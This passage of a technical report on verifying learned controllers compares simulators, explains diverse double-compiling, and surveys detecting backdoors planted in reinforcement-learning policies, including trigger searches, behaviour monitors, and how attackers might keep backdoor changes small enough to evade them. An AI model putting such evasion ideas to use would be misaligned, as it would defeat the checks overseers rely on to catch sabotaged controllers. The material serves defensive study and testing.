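A NASA project shows what comparing separate implementations can reveal. *Check-Cases for Verification of 6-Degree-of-Freedom Flight Vehicle Simulations* (Murri, Jackson and Shelton, 2015) compares seven simulation tools, six from NASA centres and one open-source. The tools' developers had derived the equations of motion independently, but all the participants used the same descriptions of the vehicles, which ranged from a falling cannonball and a tumbling brick to an F-16 fighter and a two-stage rocket.

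The comparison exposed coding errors, wrong starting conditions and invalid assumptions. Once the participants corrected these, the tools generally agreed well. Small differences remained, for example because some tools looked up air density in a table while others calculated it from a formula. The comparison couldn't have revealed a mistake in the shared descriptions, such as a wrong engine thrust for the F-16.

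The participants began with very simple cases. In *Further Development of Verification Check-cases for Six-Degree-of-Freedom Flight Vehicle Simulations*, Jackson, Madden and colleagues list a sphere dropped without air resistance, which tests gravity and basic motion, then spheres with air resistance, and then wind. If two tools agree until wind is added, an engineer knows to check how each one handles wind. For two pump-station twins, the equivalent would be to fill the sump with the pumps off, then run one pump, then simulate a storm.

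NASA's *6DOF Check Cases* describes a later use of the method, with eight of the agency's simulation tools and a set of cases for flights near the Moon.

### Humanoid robots in an unfamiliar physics engine

Learned policies can react much more strongly to a change of simulator than NASA's vehicles, which followed fixed manoeuvres or conventional control laws. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to make a simulated humanoid robot copy 14 human movements, using the physics engines of IsaacSim, IsaacGym and Genesis. They then tested the policies in the other simulators, including MuJoCo, which they had not used in training. An attempt succeeded if the robot's average position error never exceeded half a metre.

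| Training simulator | Success in IsaacSim | Success in IsaacGym | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 96% | 14% | 60% | 4% |
| IsaacGym | 32% | 100% | 23% | 50% |
| Genesis | 72% | 4% | 100% | 12% |

All three policies succeeded at least 96% of the time in the training simulator, so an acceptance test there would have approved their performance. Lei and colleagues matched the robot's description, friction, gravity and motor settings as closely as they could, so different robots or tasks can't be the main cause of the low scores in the other simulators. The remaining differences were in how the engines calculate contact and advance the motion through time.

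Training in all three simulators at once raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56%. Lei and colleagues report a comparison with varying parameters within one engine, which leaves its method of calculation unchanged, for only one movement. In that movement, policies trained with varied parameters in one engine succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo, while the policy trained in three engines always succeeded.

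Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any single one, but the proof assumes that reality is closer to some blend of the simulators than to any one of them. Suppose three engines modeled the tank with delays of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 seconds. No blend of these is closer to the real delay of 2.5 seconds than 1.2 is, so the assumption fails.

Policies trained in several engines also worked on a real humanoid, a Unitree G1, but Lei and colleagues give no success rates for these trials. The trials also don't show whether a policy that fails in MuJoCo would fail on the robot. The 4% is therefore good evidence that the policy depends on its training simulator, but not an estimate of how often the policy would fail on real hardware.

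### The same scenarios in two automotive simulators

Simulators from different companies can disagree even about simple scenes. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, a car drove along a straight road while one pedestrian crossed. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position varied.

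A search program looked for collisions and near misses and produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and safe otherwise. They then ran every scenario in the other simulator. There, they also counted a scenario as safe if the car and pedestrian no longer came close.

| Simulator in which the search found the scenarios | Unsafe scenarios | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe scenarios | Still safe in the other simulator |
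|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 133 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 164 (100%) |

The two simulators gave the same verdict on only 53% of the scenarios found in PreScan. Some failures would probably have disappeared anyway, because the search picked the worst cases in one simulator, and cases chosen this way tend to look milder in another. But this effect should apply in both directions, so it doesn't explain why 90% of the Pro-SiVIC failures recurred in PreScan while only 34% of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC.

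In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. So most of the difference came from the simulated movement rather than from PeVi's detection. But in both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario that the searches found at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, but they didn't compare either of the two they used with a real car, so their results don't show which was right when the two disagreed. PeVi also wasn't trained in either simulator, so the study tests how much simulators differ and doesn't show how much a policy adapts to the one it was trained in.

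### Identical and fraternal twins in weather forecasting

Weather researchers have long had to deal with the effect of using one model in two roles, and they also use the word "twin" for it. Before anyone builds a new weather satellite, researchers often estimate how much it would improve forecasts. They run a model for some weeks and treat its output as the real weather. They then calculate what the satellite would have observed, add measurement errors, and give the observations to a forecasting model.

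In an *identical twin* experiment, the same model produces the "weather" and the forecasts. The forecasts start from imperfect observations, but the model contains no error, so the results are usually too optimistic. In a *fraternal twin* experiment, the forecasts come from a related but different model, such as another version or configuration.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Experiments with a Large Numerical Model*, Lorenz (1982) measured this effect for ordinary forecasts. He compared successive forecasts from one European model to see how fast small differences would grow if the model were perfect. Errors measured against the real weather grew faster. From the gap he concluded that a perfect model's ten-day forecasts could be as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Testing the model against itself therefore overstated how far ahead it could forecast by about three days.

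A fraternal twin can also give a misleading answer, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a twin's forecasts of the sump level have a typical error of 3 cm from imperfect starting measurements and 4 cm from wrong physics. If the two are independent, the real error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 cm. An identical twin experiment would report 3 cm. If a fraternal twin also has a physics error of 4 cm, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' physics errors, the experiment would report

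√(3² + 2 × 4² × (1 − ρ)) cm

This is 3.5 cm for closely related models with ρ = 0.9, and 5 cm when ρ = 0.5. For models with unrelated errors, it is 6.4 cm, which is worse than the true value because it also counts the second model's errors against the first. Similarly, a test twin that resembles the training twin will make the controller look better than it is, and one with many errors of its own will reject sound controllers.

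### How to run a cross-simulator test

The engineers first freeze the policy by saving a copy and not changing it again. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) did this with a robot arm that picks up mugs, taking a saved policy from one physics engine and running it in another without retraining. *MASkillBlender* (2026) also moved policies between simulators, for two tasks involving pairs of humanoid robots. One task transferred directly, but for the other, the researchers first trained the policy further with more varied parameters. In an acceptance test, the further-trained policy would count as a new one.

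Both simulators need matching scenarios and interfaces, with the same storm, the same starting level, and signals in the same units and order. If the training simulator reports the level in metres and the other reports it in centimetres, the policy will react as if the water were 100 times as deep. Borg and colleagues took two months to move their tests from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC, and the software around PeVi then missed about a fifth of the messages from the new simulator. They ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result so that lost messages wouldn't affect the comparison. NASA's participants left out one of their 17 atmospheric cases because they couldn't agree on the test inputs.

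The twins should share the same scenario and signals, but each twin's builders should work out separately how the plant responds. If engineers copy the valve delay from the training twin to make the comparison fair, they remove the difference that could have exposed the error. Engineers also need to record any simplifications. In the mug experiment, the researchers used simpler shapes for the mug handle and fingertips and standardised the lift after contact. The result therefore covers how the policy approaches and grips the mug, but not how well it lifts it.

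The engineers also set tolerances before they see any results. NASA's participants set none, and Jackson and colleagues write that "acceptable agreement" remained subjective. That was reasonable for a project meant to find errors in simulators, but an owner with a deadline could decide afterwards that almost any difference was acceptable. For a pump station, the tolerances might be 10 cm for the highest sump level and two pump starts a day. To choose them, engineers could run the old hand-written controller in both twins and see how much the results normally differ.

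In Borg and colleagues' tests, the simulators agreed fairly well on distances but often disagreed on the time left before a collision, which depended on their sensor models. The researchers suggest using measures that depend less on a simulator's internal details. This reduces false alarms, but the dangerous error may not affect a measure on which all simulators agree.

If the results differ by more than the tolerance, the engineers should start looking for the cause by repeating the original run. *PhySA* (2026), a study of a method for training humanoid robots to walk more smoothly, shows why. In one MuJoCo run, the method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. In three further MuJoCo runs the average reduction was 7.2%, which could easily be chance, and in three runs in another simulator it was 2.2%. Without the repeats in MuJoCo, the researchers might have blamed the change of simulator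 for the drop from 59.5% to 2.2%.

If the difference persists, the engineers can compare the twins on simpler cases until they find the assumption or line of code responsible. Then they need to find out which twin is right, usually by measuring something on the plant. Averaging the two results would not help. For the tank, the average of a correct delay of 2.5 seconds and a wrong one of 1 second is 1.75 seconds, and the bad controller passes at that delay.

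The test simulator must also stay out of training and tuning. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes MuJoCo as the validation simulator, but the robot's final policy was also trained in a MuJoCo-like environment before it ran on hardware. The hardware still provided a separate check. If an owner adjusted a pump policy until it passed in the test twin and then accepted it on that result, the test twin would have become a second training twin. After a failed test and retraining, the owner needs new evidence, such as a third model or measurements that nobody used to adjust the policy.

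### False alarms

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tried to reduce false alarms in driving-software tests by combining two general-purpose simulators, which they call "digital siblings". They used the pair to predict failures in a third simulator, a digital twin of a small electric car. They tested two versions each of three lane-keeping neural networks and multiplied the failure probabilities from the two siblings, so that a road counted as dangerous only if the car failed in both.

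In four of the six cases, the two sibling simulators' combined prediction correlated more strongly with failures in the digital twin than either sibling's prediction did alone. For one network, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the individual siblings. However, the networks had learned from images from all three simulators, so none was completely new to them.

Multiplying the failure probabilities from the two twins makes sense for choosing which failures to investigate first in expensive road tests, but it would be dangerous as an acceptance rule. Suppose the bad tank controller has a failure probability of 0 in the training twin and 1 in a test twin with the right delay. The product is 0, so the controller would pass even though the test twin exposed the error. A failure in either twin should stop approval until somebody has explained it.

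This stricter rule means more false alarms, and the driving experiments give some idea of how many. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems failed. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three of their simulators, and in all five repeats in any simulator not used for the search. By this standard, 47% of the failures found with one simulator were valid, compared with 70% of those found by searching in two simulators together. Part of this improvement comes from the method itself, because a failure found by searching in two simulators has already occurred in two of the required three.

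Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators points to a real defect and that other failures probably come from the simulators. They suspect, for example, that the car in one simulator failed more often because it couldn't steer as sharply. But agreement between simulators doesn't prove that they are right. If two tank twins used the wrong data sheet and a third used the measured delay, a failure that appeared only in the third would be real, but their method would reject it.

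As a rough example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 controllers that pass in their training twins are unsafe, and that the test twin catches 30 of them (60%) but also wrongly fails 190 of the 950 safe ones (20%). Only 30 of the 220 alarms, about 14%, are then real. If each investigation costs $20,000, finding one unsafe controller costs about $147,000, which is far less than the cost of a $100 million flood.

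Matching the simulators more closely would reduce false alarms. If it lowered the rate from 20% to 5% without hiding any real errors, about 39% of the alarms would be real.

Controllers that operate far from their limits also cause fewer false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict when two simulators would disagree, and most of the predicted disagreements lay between the kinds of road on which the car passed and those on which it failed. In the tank, the correct gain of 0.296 keeps the level stable for any delay up to about 5.3 seconds, so a test twin with a delay of 2.7 seconds instead of 2.5 would still pass the controller. With a gain of 0.591, the real level swings many times before settling, and the same test twin would fail the controller. That failure would strictly be a false alarm, but it would give the owner a good reason to look for a better gain.

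## Training a second controller to look for planted changes

A clean second simulator won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger comes up during the test. But an owner could also train another policy in that simulator and look for inputs on which the two policies behave differently. Programmers can use a similar comparison to find sabotage in a *compiler*, the program that translates human-readable source code into an executable file that the computer runs.

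### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes sabotaging a C compiler. When the altered compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program, it made the compiled program accept a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added another that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the new compiler.

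He then compiled the altered source once and deleted both changes from it. The source was now clean, but every new version built with the sabotaged compiler contained both changes. Rebuilding from clean source doesn't help if the only compiler available is the sabotaged one. An owner who retests a policy in the altered twin that trained it has much the same problem.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a solution that uses a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's supplier says that it compiled itself from its published source code. The owner checks this in three steps:

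1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its file won't match the suspect's, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler's file, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it behaves identically to the new compiler, so both produce identical files from the same source code. The files differ if the suspect compiler contains sabotage that its source code lacks.

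Wheeler proves that a match means the executable corresponds to its source code, given certain assumptions. The second compiler, the computers, the comparison program and the process for obtaining the files must be free of sabotage that would affect the result. The second compiler must also interpret the programming language in the way the source code requires. A clean compiler will match reliably only if it is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. After a match, somebody still has to read the source code to make sure it is harmless.

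Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a sabotaged one and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. He recommends first rebuilding the suspect compiler using its original process. In his experience this often fails, because many organisations don't record everything they need to repeat the build.

He also considers whether the method is undermined by Knight and Leveson's experiment, which showed that separately written programs can share mistakes. He answers that two programmers may well make the same mistake, but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying sabotage by accident. This probably applies to twins too. Two teams might both leave a slow valve out of their models, but they wouldn't both accidentally train a policy to close the valves after the same six humidity readings. Shared errors are less of a problem when the owner is looking for a backdoor,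 as long as the attacker can't alter both twins.

### Comparing two policies

For a controller, the twin and the training program take the place of the compiler, and the policy takes the place of the executable. The reward and the description of the task correspond to the source code. The owner could proceed like this:

1. Get a second simulator that shares no code or supplier with the first. If both use the same altered library, both can plant the same backdoor.
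2. Train several reference policies in the second simulator, with the same reward, measurements and actions as the suspect policy.
3. Collect ordinary inputs from both simulators and from the plant's records. Add inputs that neither simulator produces by itself, such as humidity readings that jump up and down or a temperature sensor stuck at one value.
4. Give every input to every policy and record the actions.
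5. Investigate the inputs on which the suspect policy's action is far from those of the reference policies.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this procedure on policies trained in separate simulators, so we can only infer its usefulness from the compiler case.

One advantage is speed, because the owner only has to evaluate the policies, not simulate the plant. In the earlier example, a trigger of six humidity readings has a trillion possible combinations. A computer that evaluated a small policy a million times a second could try them all in about 12 days, with the other inputs held fixed. With eight readings, it would take more than 300 years.

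If the owner compares the policies, an attacker has to alter both simulators. If the owner instead ran the plant with one of the reference policies, an attacker who knew this could alter just the simulator that trained it. A policy trained in a rough second simulator may also waste energy. Wheeler gives similar reasons for not always using the trusted compiler, which may be too slow or too limited for everyday work and would become the attacker's new target if the owner relied on it alone.

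### Why policies won't match like compilers

Wheeler can demand an exact match because the source code determines what the new compiler does, whereas a reward doesn't fully determine a policy. Suppose two clean twins of the tank have delays of 2.4 and 2.6 seconds, both close to the real one. Training on them gives controllers with gains of 0.308 and 0.284 per second. Both controllers control the tank well, but their actions differ by about 8% whenever the level is off target.

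The owner therefore needs to set a tolerance, which is hard when actions are on or off. If one policy starts the third pump at 3.2 metres and another starts it at 3.4, they give that pump opposite commands between those levels, although both policies may be safe.

Training several reference policies helps because it shows how much clean policies differ from one another. But the range of their actions is too strict a limit. With ten reference policies, an eleventh clean one from the same source would fall outside the range on about 18% of inputs (2 in 11) by chance. A clean policy from another simulator would probably do so more often. The owner would therefore have to add a margin, and an attacker could try to keep the backdoor's action within it.

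Comparing compilers' executable files also exposes sabotage that hasn't run yet, because the sabotaged instructions are in the file even if nobody compiles the login program. Two separately trained neural networks have different weights throughout, so comparing their files would reveal nothing useful. The owner can only compare what the networks do on chosen inputs, which exposes a planted change only if one of those inputs contains the trigger.

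Unusual inputs, where a trigger is most likely to be, will also cause many false alarms. Neither policy learned what to do when the humidity jumps from 20% to 90% and back, so two clean policies may react quite differently. To help distinguish a backdoor from a false alarm, testers could add the same odd humidity sequence to many ordinary plant conditions. If the suspect policy closes the valves regardless of temperature and load, a backdoor is more likely than an arbitrary response to unfamiliar data. An attacker could make this check less useful by choosing a trigger that works only on hot afternoons.

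The comparison would expose biased physics much more easily. If an attacker set the tank twin's delay to 1 second, the resulting policy would have about 2.5 times the gain of one trained with the right delay, and the difference would appear on ordinary inputs. The owner would still have to measure the delay to tell which policy was wrong.

### Reading the code

A reviewer who reads the simulator's source code can find both kinds of planted change without knowing the trigger. The changes can be hard to recognise, though, because an attacker can disguise them as domain randomisation. In the robot experiment by Rathbun and colleagues, for example, the altered images could pass for simulated faults in a depth camera. Inspecting the training data is also difficult, because training may involve hundreds or thousands of simulated robots running at once.

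The owner also needs to know that the simulator comes from the code the reviewers read. With a compiler that has passed Wheeler's test, the owner could rebuild the simulator and compare it with the supplied file. This check would miss malware like fast16 unless the owner also did the training on a clean computer.

### Searching for the trigger

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for triggers much as a chess program searches for moves. Their program tries a sequence of inputs, simulates the policy's response and records how much reward the policy loses. It mostly tries variations of the most damaging sequences, but sometimes tries random ones in case a better trigger lies elsewhere. It then replays the best candidates to check that they work reliably.

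The method succeeded in over 99% of searches in a simulated contest between two humanoid robots, where certain movements by one robot triggered the other's backdoor. In the hardest tests on simulated mobile phone networks, it improved the success rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers. The search probably works best if part of a trigger already makes the policy somewhat worse. If the policy gets no worse until all six humidity readings match the trigger, the program can find the trigger only by chance.

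To check for false positives, Chen and colleagues ran the backdoored policies without their triggers, and the policies didn't fail. This doesn't show how often the search would find a damaging sequence for a clean policy, which may have weaknesses of its own. Running the same sequence on reference policies could help. If they also fail, the situation may be difficult for any controller, but if only the suspect policy fails, the owner has more reason to suspect a backdoor.

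Because the method looks for falling rewards, the search should run in a simulator that the attacker hasn't touched.

### Filters and monitors

A filter changes or rejects suspicious inputs before they reach the policy. In *state sanitisation*, for example, software learns from clean data what normal inputs look like and moves each new input closer to that pattern. Another method, STRIP, blends an input with others and checks whether the policy's response stays unusually constant.

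Other defences monitor the policy's actions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, record how likely the policy is to choose each action in clean runs, and then compute a drift score during operation:

drift = ½ × sum over actions of [(p − μ) / σ]²

Here p is the policy's current probability of choosing an action, and μ and σ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a pump policy normally gives "one pump" a probability of 90% and "two pumps" 10%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a trigger swaps these probabilities, the drift score rises to 256 from a typical value of about 1. When a high score persists, the software sometimes replaces the policy's action with one from the clean runs.

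Yu and colleagues tested several defences on backdoored policies that play video games. The average scores in Breakout were:

| Defence | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 |
| State sanitisation | 212 | 221 |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 |

The scores vary a lot from game to game, so the small differences mean little. But state sanitisation cut the ordinary score by more than half, which would be a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

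Yu and colleagues measure detection by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and BehaviorGuard scored above 0.90 in every video game tested. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean runs exceed it. At that rate, checking a plant's controller once a day would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

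A detector with a high AUC can still miss most malicious runs. *TMT* (2026) tested detectors on a robot policy that follows written instructions, using tasks that were new to the detectors. STRIP had an AUC of 94% but detected only 4% of malicious runs at its chosen threshold, and DUP-MS had an AUC of 84.1% but detected 4.86%. Several existing detectors did much better when they had clean runs from all the tasks, so the low rates may come from thresholds that didn't suit the new tasks. A threshold set for a cooling plant in spring might fail in the same way during a heatwave.

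Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor inevitably changes a policy's actions slightly even when the trigger is absent. This held for the attacks they studied, but they have not yet tested an attacker who tries to keep the change small. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) gives a reason for caution. It studies backdoors that attackers add to a network after training, and derives a bound suggesting that the smaller the altered weights on ordinary inputs, the harder it is to detect a change in performance.

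### The need for clean data

Five of the eight earlier defences that Chen and colleagues compare need clean data, which an altered simulator can't supply. BehaviorGuard also needs clean data for its record of normal behaviour.

SHINE reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. It doesn't need clean data, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it worked very well against ordinary attacks but recovered only about 72% of the lost performance when the attacker had limited the changes to the rewards. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even with the official code and help from its lead author.

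Plant records from the old controller can show what normal sensor readings look like, but not how the new policy normally responds to them. The owner could collect those responses by running the suspect policy through ordinary scenarios in a clean second simulator, even if no policy was ever trained there, and use them as the baseline for a monitor. Errors in the second simulator would make the baseline less accurate and probably cause more false alarms.

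### An experiment to test the comparison

Researchers could use the simulated tasks from Rathbun and colleagues to test whether comparing separately trained policies reveals backdoors. One team would train 60 clean policies in an unaltered simulator and 60 backdoored ones in an altered copy, using triggers that real sensors could produce. A second team would train reference policies in a different physics engine and try to identify the backdoored policies without knowing what the triggers looked like.

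The main results would be the share of backdoored policies the second team caught and the share of clean ones it wrongly flagged. If it flagged none of the 60 clean policies, the researchers could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5%. With only 20 clean policies and no false alarms, they could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 14%.

The second team should also repeat the test with reference policies trained in a clean copy of the original simulator. If the false alarms mostly disappeared, the difference between physics engines would be the likely cause. A third team could search for triggers without the reference policies, using the same amount of computing time, to find out whether the policies are worth using.

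## Checks on the controller outside any simulator

An owner can also rely less on simulators by testing the controller with real equipment, usually starting where a mistake would do little damage.

### Hardware-in-the-loop rigs

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect some real equipment to a simulation of the rest. The real part is often the control computer and its wiring, while another computer simulates the plant in real time. The test can reveal that a policy takes too long to choose an action or that a level signal arrives in the wrong units.

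The rig still contains a plant model, often one the team already uses. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing*, robotics teams tend to settle on a single "validation sim" that has to support training, validation and often the hardware-in-the-loop equipment. If the tank's engineers load their twin into the rig, the level will settle there too. Schiaparelli's test bench had the same weakness.

A rig can expose an error in the twin if it uses real equipment for the part that the twin gets wrong. Suppose the twin includes the sensor's 1-second delay but omits the valve's 1.5-second delay. If the rig contains the real valve and feeds its measured position into the simulation, the total delay is 2.5 seconds and the simulated level oscillates. If the rig uses the twin's simulated valve instead, the valve's delay is still missing and the bad controller passes.

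*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) combined a real drone's motion with simulated images of the obstacles. The drone completed all its runs on three tracks, both in this set-up and in fully real flight, but the fully real laps took 16–23% longer. On one track, the lap time rose from 3.5 to 4.3 seconds, so a drone required to finish within 4 seconds would have passed the test but missed the limit in real flight.

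Rigs are also slow because real equipment can't run faster than real time, so a thousand hours of storms take about six weeks.

Some engineers also train on the rig. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for tuning an engine's control unit that learned entirely on a rig. The researchers chose the rig because it balanced cost and realism and because unexpected behaviour would be safe there. They also evaluated the agent's progress on it. Any error in the rig's simulated parts would affect both the training and an acceptance test done there, so independent evidence would have to come from a vehicle or another rig.

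*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark built on a twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, proposes using a small physical cooling system for checks outside the simulator. These checks need no plant model, but the small system can respond differently from the full-size one. If its pipes are a tenth as long and the water flows at the same speed, the water passes through them in a tenth of the time. With this shorter delay, a controller that reacts too strongly for the full-size system could be stable on the small one.

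### Shadow operation

In *shadow operation*, or shadow mode, the policy only proposes actions while the old controller runs the plant. Shadow operation needs little equipment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that has shadowed 104 cooling units in a hotel since September 2026, using one processor core and 2 GB of memory. It proposes valve positions every five minutes.

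In the first results, the proposals generally moved in the right direction as rooms warmed up, but they jumped between extremes for one type of unit that was missing from the policy's training. The fans in these units were off in 23% of the readings, although the earlier records showed them as always on. Ali and colleagues couldn't yet draw conclusions about energy because a meter needed repair.

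Shadow operation can't show how the plant would respond to the policy. Suppose the tank's old controller has the right gain, 0.296, and the learned one has the gain of 0.739 that would make the real level oscillate. After a disturbance, the old controller brings the level back to its target. The learned controller reads the same level and proposes corrections 2.5 times as strong, which shrink to zero as the level recovers. Even a year of logs wouldn't reveal the oscillation. An engineer might notice the factor of 2.5, but the proposals alone don't show whether stronger corrections would help or make the tank unstable.

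Shadow operation also tests the policy only in the conditions that the old controller allows. If the old rules start all the pumps when the water in the sump is two metres deep, shadow operation on ordinary days won't show what the policy does at four metres.

*LC-Opt* describes shadow operation as a way to verify performance on real data "without any risk", but this is too optimistic because performance depends on what happens after the policy acts. Ali and colleagues treat shadow results as evidence about the controller's advice, and say that only a trial in which the controller moves the valves can provide evidence about comfort and energy.

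### Trials with limited authority

The owner can then let the policy control part of the plant within narrow limits. *LC-Opt* plans to start with supervised control of noncritical equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends limiting the policy's authority or adding a safety layer at first, and warns that a policy collecting new data on the plant must already meet the safety requirements of a working controller.

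For the tank, engineers could limit the learned controller to corrections that change the level by at most half a centimetre per second. A one-millimetre disturbance would grow into a visible swing within a minute. After the level crosses its target, the correction takes 2.5 seconds to reverse, so the overshoot can't exceed 1.25 centimetres. The engineers would discover the instability quickly and at little risk.

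*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two unusually well-documented trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. A learned controller adjusted the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supplied cold water to several university buildings in the first trial and to a complex with shops, flats and a clinic in the second. Each trial lasted three months, and the learned controller and Trane's conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

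The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. It stayed within the limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the conventional rules did. The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they trained the controller on operating data and retrained its model every day.

Trane's rules stayed in use until an operator switched to the learned controller. Control returned to those rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or couldn't find an allowed action, and staff could also switch it off at any time. Preparing for this took considerable work because the engineers and facility managers had to write down 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, some of which turned out to conflict.

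These trials are good evidence that a learned controller can save energy on real plants, but weaker evidence about extreme conditions, because they took place between the warm and cool seasons. The savings were also smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment was close to capacity and had less margin if something went wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

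*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists several other deployments, including at four coal-fired power plants in China. For data-centre cooling, however, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment hasn't kept up with the algorithms.

The limits that make a trial safe also restrict what operators can learn from it. If they take over whenever the sump level reaches three metres, they don't see how the policy behaves at four. When the owner relaxes the limits, the policy can reach conditions that the trial didn't cover.

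### How many trials are enough

Suppose a policy fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%.

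The time required depends on how often the relevant conditions occur:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Time at one trial a day | Average time if each trial needs a fifty-year storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 month | 1,500 years |
| 300 | 1% | 10 months | 15,000 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 years | 150,000 years |

Luo and colleagues used learned control on alternate days for three months, or about 45 days at each site. Even 45 independent days without a failure would only show that the policy fails on fewer than about 7% of days. These days aren't fully independent, because neighbouring days have similar weather. The policy was also retrained daily, so the trial didn't test one fixed policy.

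Energy savings are much quicker to measure. Ali and colleagues calculate that a trial of about four weeks could measure a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, and that a 5% saving would take about four months. Owners could therefore have good evidence that a controller saves money long before they have comparable evidence that it is safe.

Extending a field trial isn't a practical way to test for rare hazards. A fifty-year storm has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, so a trial at a pump station would have to run for almost 150 years to have a 95% chance of including one. Engineers still have to rely on simulators for such conditions.

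### Runtime limits and fallback controllers

Since trials can't rule out rare failures, owners also need protection that stays active after the controller enters service. The simplest kind limits the controller's actions. In the hotel system, the software lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, regardless of the policy's output. If a backdoor made the policy close a fully open valve, the valve would take 45 minutes to close, giving operators some time to notice. But the limit would also slow a correct response to an emergency, and it wouldn't stop a gradual harmful action.

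A penalty in the reward cannot replace an enforced limit. In Grosvenor and colleagues' simulations of aircraft teams, the controller received a penalty for flying aircraft too close together, but it could trade that penalty against other goals. An improved version raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.

In another arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, a learned controller normally runs the plant while a monitor checks whether the plant is approaching the edge of its safe range. If it is, the monitor switches control to a simple, trusted controller. Grosvenor and colleagues trace this architecture to work by Sha in 2001. In a pump station, the monitor could be a float switch that starts all the pumps at a certain water level.

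The monitor works the same way whatever causes the learned controller to fail, so it can protect against both accidental errors and backdoors. It won't detect a hazard it doesn't measure, such as a pump bearing overheating while the water level is normal. Using the fallback also gives up some of the learned controller's benefit. DEPLOY-RL's fallback ran in 11.4% of simulated episodes. If the learned controller saved 10% and the fallback saved nothing, that much use would reduce the overall saving to about 8.9%.

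The monitor also has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests whether a learned driving controller can complete the manoeuvre and hand back a car that is still recoverable. In 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions, only 16.9% met the acceptance criteria. Luo and colleagues' trials involved a planned handover almost every day. This is useful practice, but a planned handover is easier than one during a fault.

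### How the twin's errors return

A fallback controller can have the same error as the learned one. If engineers tune the tank's fallback in the twin with the 1-second delay, they will probably choose a gain of about 0.739 again. The monitor would correctly detect the growing oscillation, but the fallback it switches to would also make the oscillation grow.

The monitor's settings can also be wrong. Take the pump station with the altered twin, in which the pumps deliver 700 litres a second above four metres instead of the real 500. Suppose the water is one metre deep, the sump overflows at six metres, and a storm brings in 600 litres a second for 30 minutes. The pumps stay off until the float switch starts them:

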